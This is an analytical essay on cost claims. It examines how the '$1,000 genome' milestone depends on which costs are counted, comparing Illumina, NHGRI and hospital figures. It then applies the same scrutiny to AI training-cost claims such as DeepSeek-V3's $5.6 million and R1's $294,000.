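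Illumina stated these conditions more openly in its later sales literature. The specification sheet *HiSeq X Series of Sequencing Systems* begins its promise of a $1,000 genome with the words "When used at scale". The January 2015 brochure *Sequencing power for every scale* includes a footnote to the $1,000 claim, warning that depreciation schedules and labor may differ between institutions.

### Changing the assumptions

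The table shows how much difference those conditions could make, starting from Illumina's figures and changing one or two assumptions at a time. Using the machines half as much doubles depreciation per genome. Writing them off over three years instead of four raises it by a third, because a third of the price is charged to each year instead of a quarter.

| Assumptions | Reagents | Depreciation | Preparation and labor | Total |
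|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina's: four years, full use | $797 | $137 | $65 | $999 |
| Three years, full use | $797 | $137 × 4/3 = $183 | $65 | $1,045 |
| Four years, half use | $797 | $137 × 2 = $274 | $65 | $1,136 |
| Three years, half use | $797 | $137 × 4/3 × 2 = $365 | $65 | $1,227 |
| Four years, full use, one sample in 16 fails | $12,750 / 15 = $850 | $137 × 16/15 = $146 | $65 × 16/15 = $69 | $1,065 |

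Every change pushes the total above $1,000, since the original figure was only a dollar below it, but none pushes it far. Even with half use and a three-year write-off, the genome costs $1,227, less than a third of the $4,000 that Illumina had been claiming for its previous machine. The half-use rows are probably a little low, because they assume that labor per genome stays at $65, and a laboratory can't easily halve its staff when samples run short.

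The three-year row is there because Flatley said in the announcement that the calculation was in line with NHGRI's method for its cost curve. Illumina had also added its own 2014 data point to NHGRI's graph. But NHGRI writes off machines over three years, and matching that alone would have given $1,045. NHGRI also counts overhead and initial data processing, which Illumina's published list leaves out. Overhead could easily matter more than depreciation. At the 50% rate in the ddgenome example, which is only illustrative, $999 becomes about $1,500. Real rates vary, but even a 1% rate would have pushed the total above $1,000.

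In the first year, machines ran at close to half capacity. A fully used machine reads 1,800 genomes a year and needs about $1.4 million of reagents. Soon after the launch, a JPMorgan analyst said on the investor call recorded in Illumina's *Q4 2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2014) that he was assuming customers would buy $1 million to $1.2 million of reagents per machine. A year later, Core Genomics recorded an actual figure of $600,000 to $650,000. If that is an annual rate, the average machine was reading roughly 780 genomes a year, about 43% of capacity. Depreciation would then be about $320 per genome and the total cost about $1,180.

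That estimate is rough. The machines arrived throughout 2014, and a laboratory needs some months to get a new system running smoothly, so use may well have risen later. The busiest centers may also have done much better than average. But in the first year the typical HiSeq X genome probably came to more than $1,000, even by Illumina's method of calculating the cost.

### Cost or price?

Reagents make up 80% of Illumina's $999, and Illumina set their price. In the last quarter of 2013, its gross margin was about 71%, so it kept 71 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct costs of what it sold. That average covers all its products, and the margin on HiSeq X reagents could have been higher or lower. Still, the reagents must have sold for a good deal more than they cost to make.

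The clearest evidence comes from the HiSeq X Five, the smaller system that Illumina introduced in January 2015. *A Restless Illumina on Display in CEO's J.P. Morgan Address* (Krol, 2015) reported that its five machines were priced at $6 million, or $200,000 more per machine than in a set of ten. The machines were the same, but Core Genomics put the cost of a genome on the X Five at $1,400.

The higher price of the X Five's machines explains very little of the extra $400 per genome. Five machines could read about 9,000 genomes a year, so depreciation over four years comes to $6 million spread over 36,000 genomes, or $167 each, about $30 more than on the X Ten. Most of the rest comes from the running cost, which was just over $10 per billion bases on the X Five and $7 on the X Ten. That adds more than $330 for the 112.5 billion bases in each genome. It appears that a customer with five machines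 paid over 40% more per base to run them than a customer with ten, and that Illumina could have brought the smaller customer's cost per genome below $1,000, or raised the larger customer's above it, by changing its prices.

The X Five also showed that there was no technical reason a laboratory had to have ten machines. Core Genomics' *How many genomes can the world sequence per year on X Ten?* (2016) called it debatable whether Illumina had needed to launch the system at $1,000 or with such a large capacity.

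The price of sequencing had depended on competition before. In 2013 the geneticist Neil Hall predicted that sequencing costs would level off, and the blog Biotech Marketer replied that the recent pause in falling costs had a market cause rather than a technical one. About two years earlier, Illumina had said that its machines could produce more than a trillion bases per run in its own laboratory, but it had not released the upgrade. The blogger thought Illumina had no reason to release it, since its only competitor in large-scale sequencing had nearly given up.

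The $1,000 was still a real cost to customers, who had to spend $797 on reagents regardless of what those reagents cost to manufacture. NHGRI's figures are also based on what sequencing centers spend, which depends on suppliers' prices. But the date the threshold was reached is weaker evidence about the technology than it seems. With the same machines, Illumina could have announced a $1,200 genome in January 2014 and a $1,000 genome the following year, and a chart of the announcements would have looked like steady technical progress.

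### Objections and replies

Many early headlines repeated Illumina's claim. Bloomberg Businessweek first reported as fact that the $1,000 genome was here, then added "according to Illumina" in a second story a day later. Illumina's shares rose more than 10% that Friday.

Tabitha Powledge, who covered both stories for the Genetic Literacy Project, objected mainly that a person still could not go to a laboratory and have their genome sequenced for $1,000. The figure excluded overhead, any markup by the testing company, and analysis. Lockwood (2014), in *The $1000 Genome*, put the computing alone at $35 to $80 per genome, excluding storage. Powledge also pointed out that NHGRI, which had set the goal, was still funding research toward a $1,000 genome that year, as if the goal had not been met.

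Dark Daily's *Is Illumina's $1,000 Genome a Reality?* (2014) reported a diagnostics expert's view that the figure did not hold for clinical laboratories, which also have to pay specialists to interpret a patient's results. Illumina's figure also covered sequencing each sample only once. The Genetic Literacy Project cited research by Robasky and colleagues which found that high accuracy requires sequencing a sample more than once. Doing so would at least double a laboratory's reagent costs.

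The bioinformatician Mick Watson, who worked at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, did the calculation independently. He concluded, in remarks Powledge quoted, that Illumina "might be right" if a laboratory sequenced 18,000 human genomes a year for four years on each system, which he said was a lot of human genomes. His conclusion seems about right. The arithmetic holds under the stated conditions, so a skeptic should examine those conditions.

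The system was meant for large studies, so the objection about walk-in customers is accurate but doesn't bear on its purpose. Writing for *Nature*, Erika Check argued that personalized medicine would require comparing a very large number of genomes, perhaps millions. Most diseases involve many genes, each with a small effect, and researchers can detect small effects only in large groups. The relevant cost for such a study is the average across tens of thousands of people, not the price of one patient's genome.

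There was also disagreement over what counted as a genome. The HiSeq X's short reads left gaps in repetitive regions, including the kind of repeat that causes Huntington's disease, and were not good enough for the de novo assembly in NHGRI's original definition. Bio-IT World answered that most laboratories already sequenced genomes this way, and that nobody had complained when Illumina advertised a $4,000 genome of the same kind. This is a good defense against the charge of misleading customers, since they were genome centers and knew exactly what they were buying. It is a weaker defense of the claim to have reached the original goal, because a field can have good practical reasons to change what it normally means by "genome" without having produced what it set out to make.

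Illumina's defenders could also point to strong sales. The company had hoped to sell five systems in 2014. By January 28, two weeks after the announcement, it had sold the fourth to the New York Genome Center and the fifth to the Icelandic company Decode Genetics. A year later, Core Genomics recorded 18 customers and 201 machines, and Krol reported that 134 were already installed, so the rest were presumably on order.

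These sales show that customers could buy the HiSeq X Ten, unlike the Ion Proton's whole-genome chip. They are weaker evidence that a genome cost less than $1,000, because a center that had been paying $4,000 might well have placed the same order at $1,200 per genome. Core Genomics asked in its January 2015 notes whether anyone was "really getting $1000 per genome". By May 2016 it had counted about 320 machines worldwide, enough for 576,000 genomes a year at full use. It concluded that the system had "arguably delivered" the $1,000 genome, and that the real economics for customers and for Illumina were still unclear.

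## When did a genome cost $1,000, and by whose count?

NHGRI's record of its sequencing centers' spending is the closest thing to an independent check on Illumina's claim. For January 2014, when Illumina made its announcement, NHGRI put the cost of a human genome at $4,008. Its figure first fell below $1,000 in February 2019, about five years later.

Illumina and NHGRI measured different things, so the fourfold gap between their figures doesn't mean that Illumina was wrong. Illumina forecast the cost of a genome over four years on new, fully used machines, while NHGRI averaged its centers' recent spending across all the machines they owned. Others have counted the whole cost of a patient's test, or the price a customer pays, and have arrived at different dates for the $1,000 genome or at no date at all.

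### How NHGRI built its cost curve

The centers that NHGRI funds began reporting their output and costs in October 2001, first every six months and later every three. The famous graph was a by-product of these reports. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* explains that the institute wanted the figures for planning, because sequencing prices determined which projects it could afford.

NHGRI used the reports to calculate the centers' actual average cost per megabase, or million bases. The cost per genome is an extrapolation from that figure, because human projects did not make up most of the centers' output until 2009, and some of those covered only exomes. Earlier projects included sequencing the chicken, the honeybee and the sea urchin.

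When NHGRI narrowed its accounts from "fully loaded" to "production only" costs after 2004, its staff had to decide which work counted as production and which as development. They counted upgrading a program from version 1.0 to 1.1 as production, but designing version 1.0 as development. Testing new chemistry on a machine the center already used was production, while testing a new kind of machine was development.

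If a university bought a center's machines, NHGRI tried to count that subsidy as well. But the production cost leaves out alignment, interpretation, quality control, computer equipment and the management of individual projects.

### From a megabase to a genome

In February 2019 a megabase cost about $0.011, so NHGRI's formula for a genome of 3,000 megabases at 30x gives:

3,000 × 30 × $0.011 = $990

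NHGRI's figure for that quarter is $989, because it did not round the price first.

The same calculation settles a confusion about dates. The tables of megabase prices and genome prices in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's chapter disagree from 2016 onward. The genome table lists $989 for November 2019, but a megabase cost $0.008 that quarter, which implies $720 per genome. The genome table also lists $4,046 for May 2016, more than three times what the megabase price implies. It then repeats its figures for July and October 2015, $1,363 and $1,245.

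It looks as if someone pasted in three extra entries, which pushed everything after them three quarters too late. If the 22 later figures are moved back three places, each matches its megabase price to within rounding, and the $989 figure is dated February 2019. The correction also leaves room for a final figure missing from the chapter's genome table. The table ends at $562, but DataHub, a website that republishes NHGRI's data, gives $525 for 2022.

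NHGRI changed the coverage in the formula as the technology changed. It used 6x for the machines of the Human Genome Project era, whose reads were 500 to 600 bases long. It used 10x for one quarter, January 2008, when the data came from machines with reads of 300 to 400 bases. Since April 2008 it has used 30x, because reads of 75 to 150 bases have to overlap far more to be useful.

Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a megabase fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15, but the cost of a genome fell only fivefold, from $7.1 million to $1.4 million, because each genome now needed five times as much sequence. The figures also switched to re-sequencing in January 2008, and NHGRI notes that a species without a reference genome would need more coverage.

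The choice of coverage also affects the date at which the curve crosses $1,000. The table applies different values to NHGRI's prices.

| Coverage | First quarter below $1,000 | Cost in that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 6x, NHGRI's value for the older, longer reads | January 2014 | $802 |
| 20x, which Life Technologies called a whole genome in 2012 | July 2015 | $909 |
| 30x, NHGRI's value for short reads | February 2019 | $989 |
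| 37.5x, what a HiSeq X run supplied per genome | May 2019 | $758 |
| 50x, the top of Illumina's recommended range | November 2020 | $853 |

By coincidence, the 6x row gives the quarter of Illumina's announcement. But 6x is too low for short reads, because it would leave millions of positions unread. Vendors and laboratories have used or recommended depths from 20x to 50x, and within that range the date of the $1,000 genome varies by more than five years.

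### Why NHGRI's figure fell so late

The next table shows some of NHGRI's quarterly figures, with the misplaced ones moved back into place. The last column converts each quarter's output into the equivalent number of 30x genomes.

| Quarter ending | Cost per genome | Output, in 30x genomes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | $4,008 | 2,050 |
| October 2014 | $5,731 | 620 |
| April 2015 | $4,211 | 1,400 |
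| July 2015 | $1,363 | 7,560 |
| February 2017 | $1,015 | 10,610 |
| November 2017 | $1,844 | 6,160 |
| February 2019 | $989 | 5,520 |
| May 2019 | $606 | 10,130 |
| May 2022 | $525 | 23 |

In the nine months after Illumina declared the $1,000 genome, NHGRI's cost per genome rose by 43%, most likely because output fell by 70% over the same period. The centers still had to pay staff and write off machines, and they spread those expenses over less sequence.

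In a single quarter of 2015, the cost fell by two-thirds and output rose more than fivefold. Wetterstrand and LoTempio credit the HiSeq X Ten. They say its chemistry was largely unchanged and the gain came from running many machines in parallel.

Most of the gap between NHGRI's $4,008 and Illumina's $999 was due to timing. Once the new machines were doing much of the sequencing, about $2,650 of the $3,000 difference disappeared. The remaining $364 is about what one would expect from NHGRI's stricter accounting. Writing off Illumina's machines over three years and running them at half capacity raises Illumina's figure to $1,227 before adding any overhead. Illumina's number was a decent forecast of what large centers would soon be spending, though about a quarter too low.

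That last gap took another three and a half years to close. NHGRI's figure came within $15 of the threshold in February 2017, rose to $1,844 by November, and fell below $1,000 in February 2019. By then Illumina had been selling a successor, the NovaSeq 6000, for about two years. The HiSeq X, the machine on which Illumina based its $1,000 genome claim, quite possibly never brought NHGRI's average below $1,000.

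NHGRI's average is biased in both directions. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that a company hired only to supply sequence data might produce it for less than the curve indicates, without the extra items NHGRI cared about. But the centers worked on a scale that few laboratories could match.

The end of the curve is also less reliable than the middle. The crossing in February 2019 is based on thousands of genomes' worth of sequence, but each of the last two quarters, in early 2022, is based on the equivalent of 23 genomes. The output for those two quarters is the same down to the megabase, which suggests that someone divided a half-year total evenly between them.

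NHGRI's graph includes a comparison line for Moore's Law, the trend by which computing power doubles about every two years. In 2008, sequencing costs began falling much faster than that line. But from July 2015 to August 2021, the cost of a genome fell only from $1,363 to $562, a factor of 2.4. A cost that halved every two years would have fallen by a factor of eight.

### A $1,000 alignment

Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that the $1,000 genome is really a "$1000 alignment". For around $1,000 in 2020, a laboratory could produce enough short reads to tell which bases a person has at most positions, but it needed a reference genome to show where each read belonged.

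A 150-base read from an Illumina machine is very accurate but may be hard to place in the genome. A 150,000-base read from an Oxford Nanopore machine contains more errors but may include enough distinctive sequence to fit in only one position. In 2020, long-read data still cost more than $1,000 per genome, and the best results came from combining several technologies, each of which added to the cost.

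Their phrase slightly overstates what the money bought. NHGRI's production cost excludes alignment, so the February 2019 figure of $989 covered only reads that were ready to align. That is far less than NHGRI had asked for in 2004, which was a de novo assembly as good as the 2002 mouse draft.

### Was there a $100,000 analysis?

In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis published a commentary in the journal *Genome Medicine* titled "The $1,000 genome, the $100,000 analysis?" The phrase became a common way to say that the cost had shifted from sequencing DNA to interpreting it. Later writers have often left out the question mark when quoting the title.

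Estimates of the analysis cost range widely because "analysis" includes several jobs. Lockwood's figure of $35 to $80 per genome, four years after Mardis's commentary, covered only the computing needed to align the reads and list the variants. Trained people must then spend time deciding which of a patient's many variants matter.

Schwarze, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *The complete costs of genome sequencing*, measured that time and everything else that went into a test. They used microcosting, which means listing and pricing every item and every minute of work that a procedure needs. They studied a National Health Service (NHS) laboratory in Oxford that used an Illumina HiSeq 4000, a machine related to the HiSeq X but less restricted. Staff filled in questionnaires on each step, from the arrival of the sample to the report for the doctor. For cancer cases alone, the team priced 98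 consumables and 132 pieces of equipment. They also allowed for repeated steps and added 20% for overhead.

The laboratory handled 399 samples a year from 224 cases. A cancer case needs two genomes, one from the tumor at 75x and one from healthy tissue at 30x, to show which mutations belong to the cancer. For a rare disease, the laboratory normally sequenced the patient and both parents, each at 30x, because the parents' genomes help rule out harmless variants. The table uses the study's exchange rate of $1.23 to the pound.

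| | Cancer case (two genomes) | Rare-disease case (three genomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing step | £4,352 | £4,659 |
| Analysis and report | £933 | £677 |
| All other steps | £416 | £539 |
| Overhead, 20% | £1,140 | £1,175 |
| Total per case | £6,841 ($8,414) | £7,050 ($8,672) |
| Total per genome | £3,420 ($4,207) | £2,350 ($2,891) |

Analysis and reporting for a cancer case, including more than 15 hours of a clinical scientist's time, cost about $1,150, roughly a hundredth of the $100,000 in Mardis's title. Sequencing cost over four times as much. In a rare-disease case, the chemicals and disposable parts for the sequencing step alone cost about $1,500 per genome.

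For routine cases, at least, the analysis did not cost $100,000. The comparison with Mardis is not entirely fair, though, because the Oxford laboratory looked mainly for variants in genes already known to cause the patient's condition. If it found none, researchers could search the rest of the genome, but the study left that work out of its main cost figure for rare diseases. Adding a typical search raised the cost by only 8%, but confirming that an unfamiliar gene causes a disease can take far longer.

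### Can a hospital reach $1,000?

Schwarze and colleagues tested whether processing more samples would lower the Oxford figure. Running the machine at its full capacity of about 1,000 samples a year reduced the cost of a rare-disease case by 11%. Unless the chemicals became cheaper, the cost per genome would not fall below about £1,930 ($2,380), however many samples the laboratory processed.

To get well under $1,000, the laboratory had to pay less for consumables too. With 2,000 samples a year and consumables at £33 per genome instead of £1,341, the total fell to £447, or $550. Interpolating between these results suggests the total would reach $1,000 when consumables cost about £340, a cut of three-quarters. The study used 2016 prices from one hospital and excluded bulk discounts, which a national service could probably negotiate.

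Sequencing supplies have since become much cheaper, but the cost of a cancer test has not fallen as much. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (April 2026) priced a test in Heidelberg on Illumina's NovaSeq X Plus, the successor to the NovaSeq 6000. The test cost €3,455 with 2,000 cases a year and ideal staffing, and €7,611 with 300 cases a year, a backup machine and cover for sick leave. A 20% overhead raised the second figure to €9,134. The researchers concluded that clinical cancer testing is "still far away" from the $1,000 genome.

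The Heidelberg test sequences the tumor's DNA at 100x, DNA from a blood sample at 30x, and the tumor's RNA, which shows which genes are active. The price per case is therefore not directly comparable with $1,000 or with the Oxford figures, but it is the price of the test a cancer doctor orders.

*The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing* (McElwee, Sansom and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 130 studies published between July 2016 and May 2024. Only seven contained a full microcosting of human genome or exome sequencing. Their whole-genome estimates vary widely by country, purpose and volume, but none is below about £1,500 per genome in 2024 prices, even when the cost of the cheapest family test is divided by three to get a per-genome figure. Most of these studies priced older machines, so they provide little evidence of what a hospital with the newest equipment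 could achieve.

Consumers can pay much less. By mid-2019 the genetic testing companies Veritas and Dante were selling whole genomes for $600 and $700. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026), a health company in San Francisco, announced a "clinical-grade" genome for anyone at $599. This offer answers Tabitha Powledge's 2014 objection that a person could not walk into a laboratory and have their genome sequenced for $1,000. But it doesn't show that the work costs $599, because a company may sell below cost to attract customers. A healthy customer's report also probably needs much less expert attention than a sick child's.

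### The date under each definition

| What "$1,000 genome" means | When someone reached it | Cost at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Reagents only, for re-sequencing at 30x | January 2014, on Illumina's prices; Clive Brown thought most vendors could claim it in 2010 | $797 |
| Illumina's sum: reagents, depreciation over four years, preparation and labor, at full use | January 2014, as a forecast | $999; about $1,180 at the first year's actual use |
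| NHGRI's production cost at 30x | February 2019 | $989 |
| Price to a consumer | By mid-2019 | $600–700 |
| Complete hospital test, per genome | In none of the microcosting studies | About $2,900–4,200 in Oxford in 2016 |
| De novo draft, as in NHGRI's 2004 grant calls | Not by 2020 | Over $1,000 for the long-read data alone |
| X Prize standard of 2011 | Nobody had demonstrated it when the contest ended in 2013 | Unknown |

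No row gives the "true" date. A research funder planning a study of 50,000 people should use NHGRI's row, since it reflects what large centers spent, but it would badly mislead a hospital manager. The de novo draft is the best row for settling the original question, because NHGRI wrote that definition before anyone had a product to sell. But by the time sequencing was cheap, most customers wanted re-sequencing.

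The sequencing industry has since become less exact about the threshold. Complete Genomics, the American arm of the Chinese sequencing company MGI, says that "$1,000 genome" means $1,000 of reagents, which is narrower than Illumina's definition. The company also points out that NHGRI, which counts more expenses, first recorded a figure under $1,000 in 2019, and it describes the milestone of 2014 as only "purportedly achieved". It then discusses the industry's next goal, the $100 genome.

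### The $200, $100 and $60 genomes

Illumina's $200 genome requires a laboratory to keep the NovaSeq X, released in 2023, running at full capacity. Ultima Genomics, an American competitor, claimed that its machine could sequence a genome for $100. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* warns that such headline prices typically leave out sample preparation, data storage and interpretation. MGI reached $100 in 2023 with a very large machine, the DNBSEQ-T20x2, according to YesPress's company profile *Complete Genomics*.

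The Heidelberg study gives enough detail to check Illumina's $200 figure. The laboratory's largest flow cell produces 52 billion reads of 150 bases, or 7.8 trillion bases. Sequencing a genome at 30x takes 90 billion bases, so one flow cell holds about 86 genomes. The study's figures imply a list price of about €16,500 for the flow cell, or roughly €190 per genome. Illumina's claim thus seems accurate, but the flow cell alone accounts for nearly all of the $200.

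The same flow cell serves only eight of Heidelberg's cancer patients, at €2,060 each, because each patient needs 130x coverage in total, more than four times as much as a 30x genome. The tumor samples were also preserved in formalin and wax, which damages DNA, and the laboratory found that only 44% of the bases it sequenced added to the coverage. It must therefore produce about 295x to get 130x of usable data.

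On October 20, 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced at a genetics conference in Montréal that an upgrade called Solaris 2.0 Max doubled its machines' output, "enabling the $60 genome". At 30x coverage, $60 per genome is 67 cents per billion bases, about a tenth of the HiSeq X's running cost. Albert (2026), in *The $60 genome and the commoditization of NGS*, linked the announcement to sequencing becoming a commodity, which buyers choose mainly by price.

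Doubling a machine's output can halve the cost of reagents per genome, but it doesn't reduce the cost of preparing a sample. In Heidelberg the chemicals for preparing DNA cost about €60 per sample, as much as Ultima's $60 headline price for an entire genome. The choice of which costs to count therefore matters much more at $60 than it did at $1,000. In 2014 depreciation, preparation and labor added $202 to Illumina's $797 of reagents, so leaving them out would have lowered the advertised price by a fifth. If those items still cost $202, a genome with $60 of reagents would cost $262, more than four times the headline price. Depreciation per genome has probably fallen, since newer machines read many more genomes, but it would have to fall a long way for $60 to be close to the full cost.

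NHGRI has no figures for any of these claims, because its curve stops in 2022. The institute now spreads its sequencing money over many smaller projects and no longer collects the same reports. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace theirs. They suggest that each manufacturer could keep one for its own machines, but then a company's declaration could be checked only against the company's own figures.

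## Which costs are left out of AI cost claims?

The closest AI counterpart to a genome priced by its reagents is the training cost that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024. The reported $5.576 million covers only the computing time for the final round of training, though many readers took it for the cost of developing the model.

### Hours times an assumed price

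To train a language model, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. The work runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and prices three stages of training:

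| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, which makes the model's answers more useful to people | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek measured the GPU hours but assumed a price of $2 an hour, as typical rent for an H800. Rent covers wear on the chip, electricity and the owner's profit, so the figure includes more kinds of cost than a reagent-only genome price does. The total also depends on the rental market. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, allows for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those rates, DeepSeek's hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

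Some people doubted the hours themselves, but they pass a simple check. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so pre-training needed about:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Spread over 2.664 million GPU hours, that total is about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 35% of an H800's top speed at standard precision. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at a lower precision, at which the chip is faster, and the figure is about 23% of that higher speed. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for this kind of work. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula and estimates 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million GPU hours, which is also close.

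The number is therefore believable for the costs it includes. Right after giving the total, the technical report states that it excludes the costs of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data." In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a system to see whether it matters. The total also excludes salaries.

The table also seems to leave out part of the cost of post-training. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the output of a model from its R1 series. The 5,000 hours in the table probably don't include the time spent making that model, since R1 itself took far longer to train.

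### How commentators read the figure

DeepSeek stated which costs it had excluded right next to the figure, but commentators left the exclusions out. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written a few weeks after V3 appeared, puts the cost at about $5.6 million, or 1/50th of the cost of comparable models, without mentioning the exclusions there. CTV News recalled later that year that investors around the world had sold technology stocks in January 2025 because they worried that DeepSeek's cheaper systems threatened the leading American companies.

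DeepSeek is partly to blame for the misreading. Its technical report refers to "our total training costs", and the abstract gives the GPU hours needed for "full training" without a caveat. Many people read only the abstract.

A comparison with rivals is fair if both sides count the same costs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares GPU hours for the final training of DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama took 30.84 million hours on a better chip, and performed about as well as V3 or worse. V3 took about one-eleventh of the hours. That saving is large and doesn't depend on GPU rental prices, but it is much smaller than a factor of 50.

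The figure is still in use. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering their own language model, lists $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 in a table of training effort and cost. That label is accurate, but the figure leaves out the cost of the researchers who work out what to train. A ministry that budgeted $5.6 million for such a project would have no money left to pay them.

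How much more V3 really cost is uncertain. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The wide range suggests that the estimators disagreed about which costs to count as well as about the facts. Some may have included the purchase of DeepSeek's chips, which the company could keep using for years afterward.

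### The $294,000 model

The same thing happened again with R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its cost only later that year, in a revised paper in *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the inputs. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, and preparing its training examples took 5,000 GPU hours:

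512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000 = about 147,000 GPU hours

At $2 an hour, this comes to $294,000. The total excludes some preparatory experiments with a smaller model, which the paper mentions without giving their cost.

The $294,000 figure for R1 also leaves out the cost of V3, whose base model DeepSeek trained further to make R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for that base model. Together the two stages cost about $5.9 million, and R1's stage accounts for only 5% of that.

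Other outlets were less careful. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* puts the cost at $294,000. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* says R1 was trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, which would have cost only $82,000 at $2 per chip per hour. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* declared a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, "completely shot down". Amodei had predicted that building a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. The cost of a short additional stage of training on an existing model has almost no bearing on that prediction. ITPro mentioned the extra $6 million a few lines later.

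Several of these reports compare the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. By that comparison, OpenAI appears to have spent at least 340 times as much as DeepSeek. Including the cost of DeepSeek's base model lowers that minimum to 17 times. Even then, the two figures may cover different expenses, because Altman did not say what the $100 million included.

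### Where a developer's money goes

Denain and Wu estimated how much of a company's research computing goes into final training runs, the runs that produce the models it releases. They took total spending on research computing from press reports for OpenAI and from stock market filings for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they converted the number of operations each released model needed into GPU hours and multiplied by a rental price, much as DeepSeek had done.

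Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went to testing ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data and training models the companies never released.

These percentages are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without it, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. Denain and Wu also assume in the main text that chips run at 5–20% of top speed during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but use 1–10% in the appendix. Even fairly large errors would not change the central finding that final runs are the smaller part of spending.

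Computing for research is itself only part of what a company spends. Epoch AI broke down the expenses of three developers:

| Share of all expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other expenses | 15% | 23% |
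| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column implies $6.8 billion of computing for 2025, based on projections that the news site The Information reported that December. Anthropic's later stock market filing makes this figure plausible. According to the research firm Sacra, the filing records $4.4 billion for the first nine months of the year, when the company was growing very fast.

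Multiplying the two sets of shares suggests that final training runs made up about 10% of MiniMax's total spending and 7% of Z.ai's. If DeepSeek spent in similar proportions, a $5.6 million run would imply total spending of roughly $55 million to $80 million. DeepSeek has not published its accounts, so this range only illustrates the scale. It is among the lower outside estimates for V3.

Whether the exclusion matters depends on what the figure is used to estimate. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from a leading company could reproduce its results for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so $5.6 million may be about right for the computing another skilled team would need to repeat them, but it is much too low as an estimate of what it cost to find those methods.

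Counting only final training runs can make AI development appear to be getting cheaper when its total cost is rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing for the final run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop, since OpenAI's research computing budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

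Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The company then spent more in the third quarter than in the whole first half. In all of 2023 it had spent $433 million (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and customers in 2025 and has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

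### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

AI companies and commentators also make claims about the cost of using a trained model. Developers usually charge by the token, but the price of a million tokens doesn't account for quality. A token from a better model is worth more, just as a genome sequenced at 30x coverage is worth more than one at 6x. Economists account for this by tracking the price of a fixed level of quality, as NHGRI did for genomes.

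Epoch AI chose performance milestones on six benchmarks, such as the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, and used three years of results to track the token price of models that could match them. The price of matching GPT-4 on those questions fell 40-fold per year, halving about every ten weeks. For other milestones, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

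Other studies found slower rates:

- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, followed the price of running whole benchmarks, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell about five- to tenfold per year. Their method takes in the number of tokens a model uses as well as the price of each.
- *The Price of Progress* also quotes a study of the "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer. This fell 24.5-fold per year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold on the harder AIME 2024.
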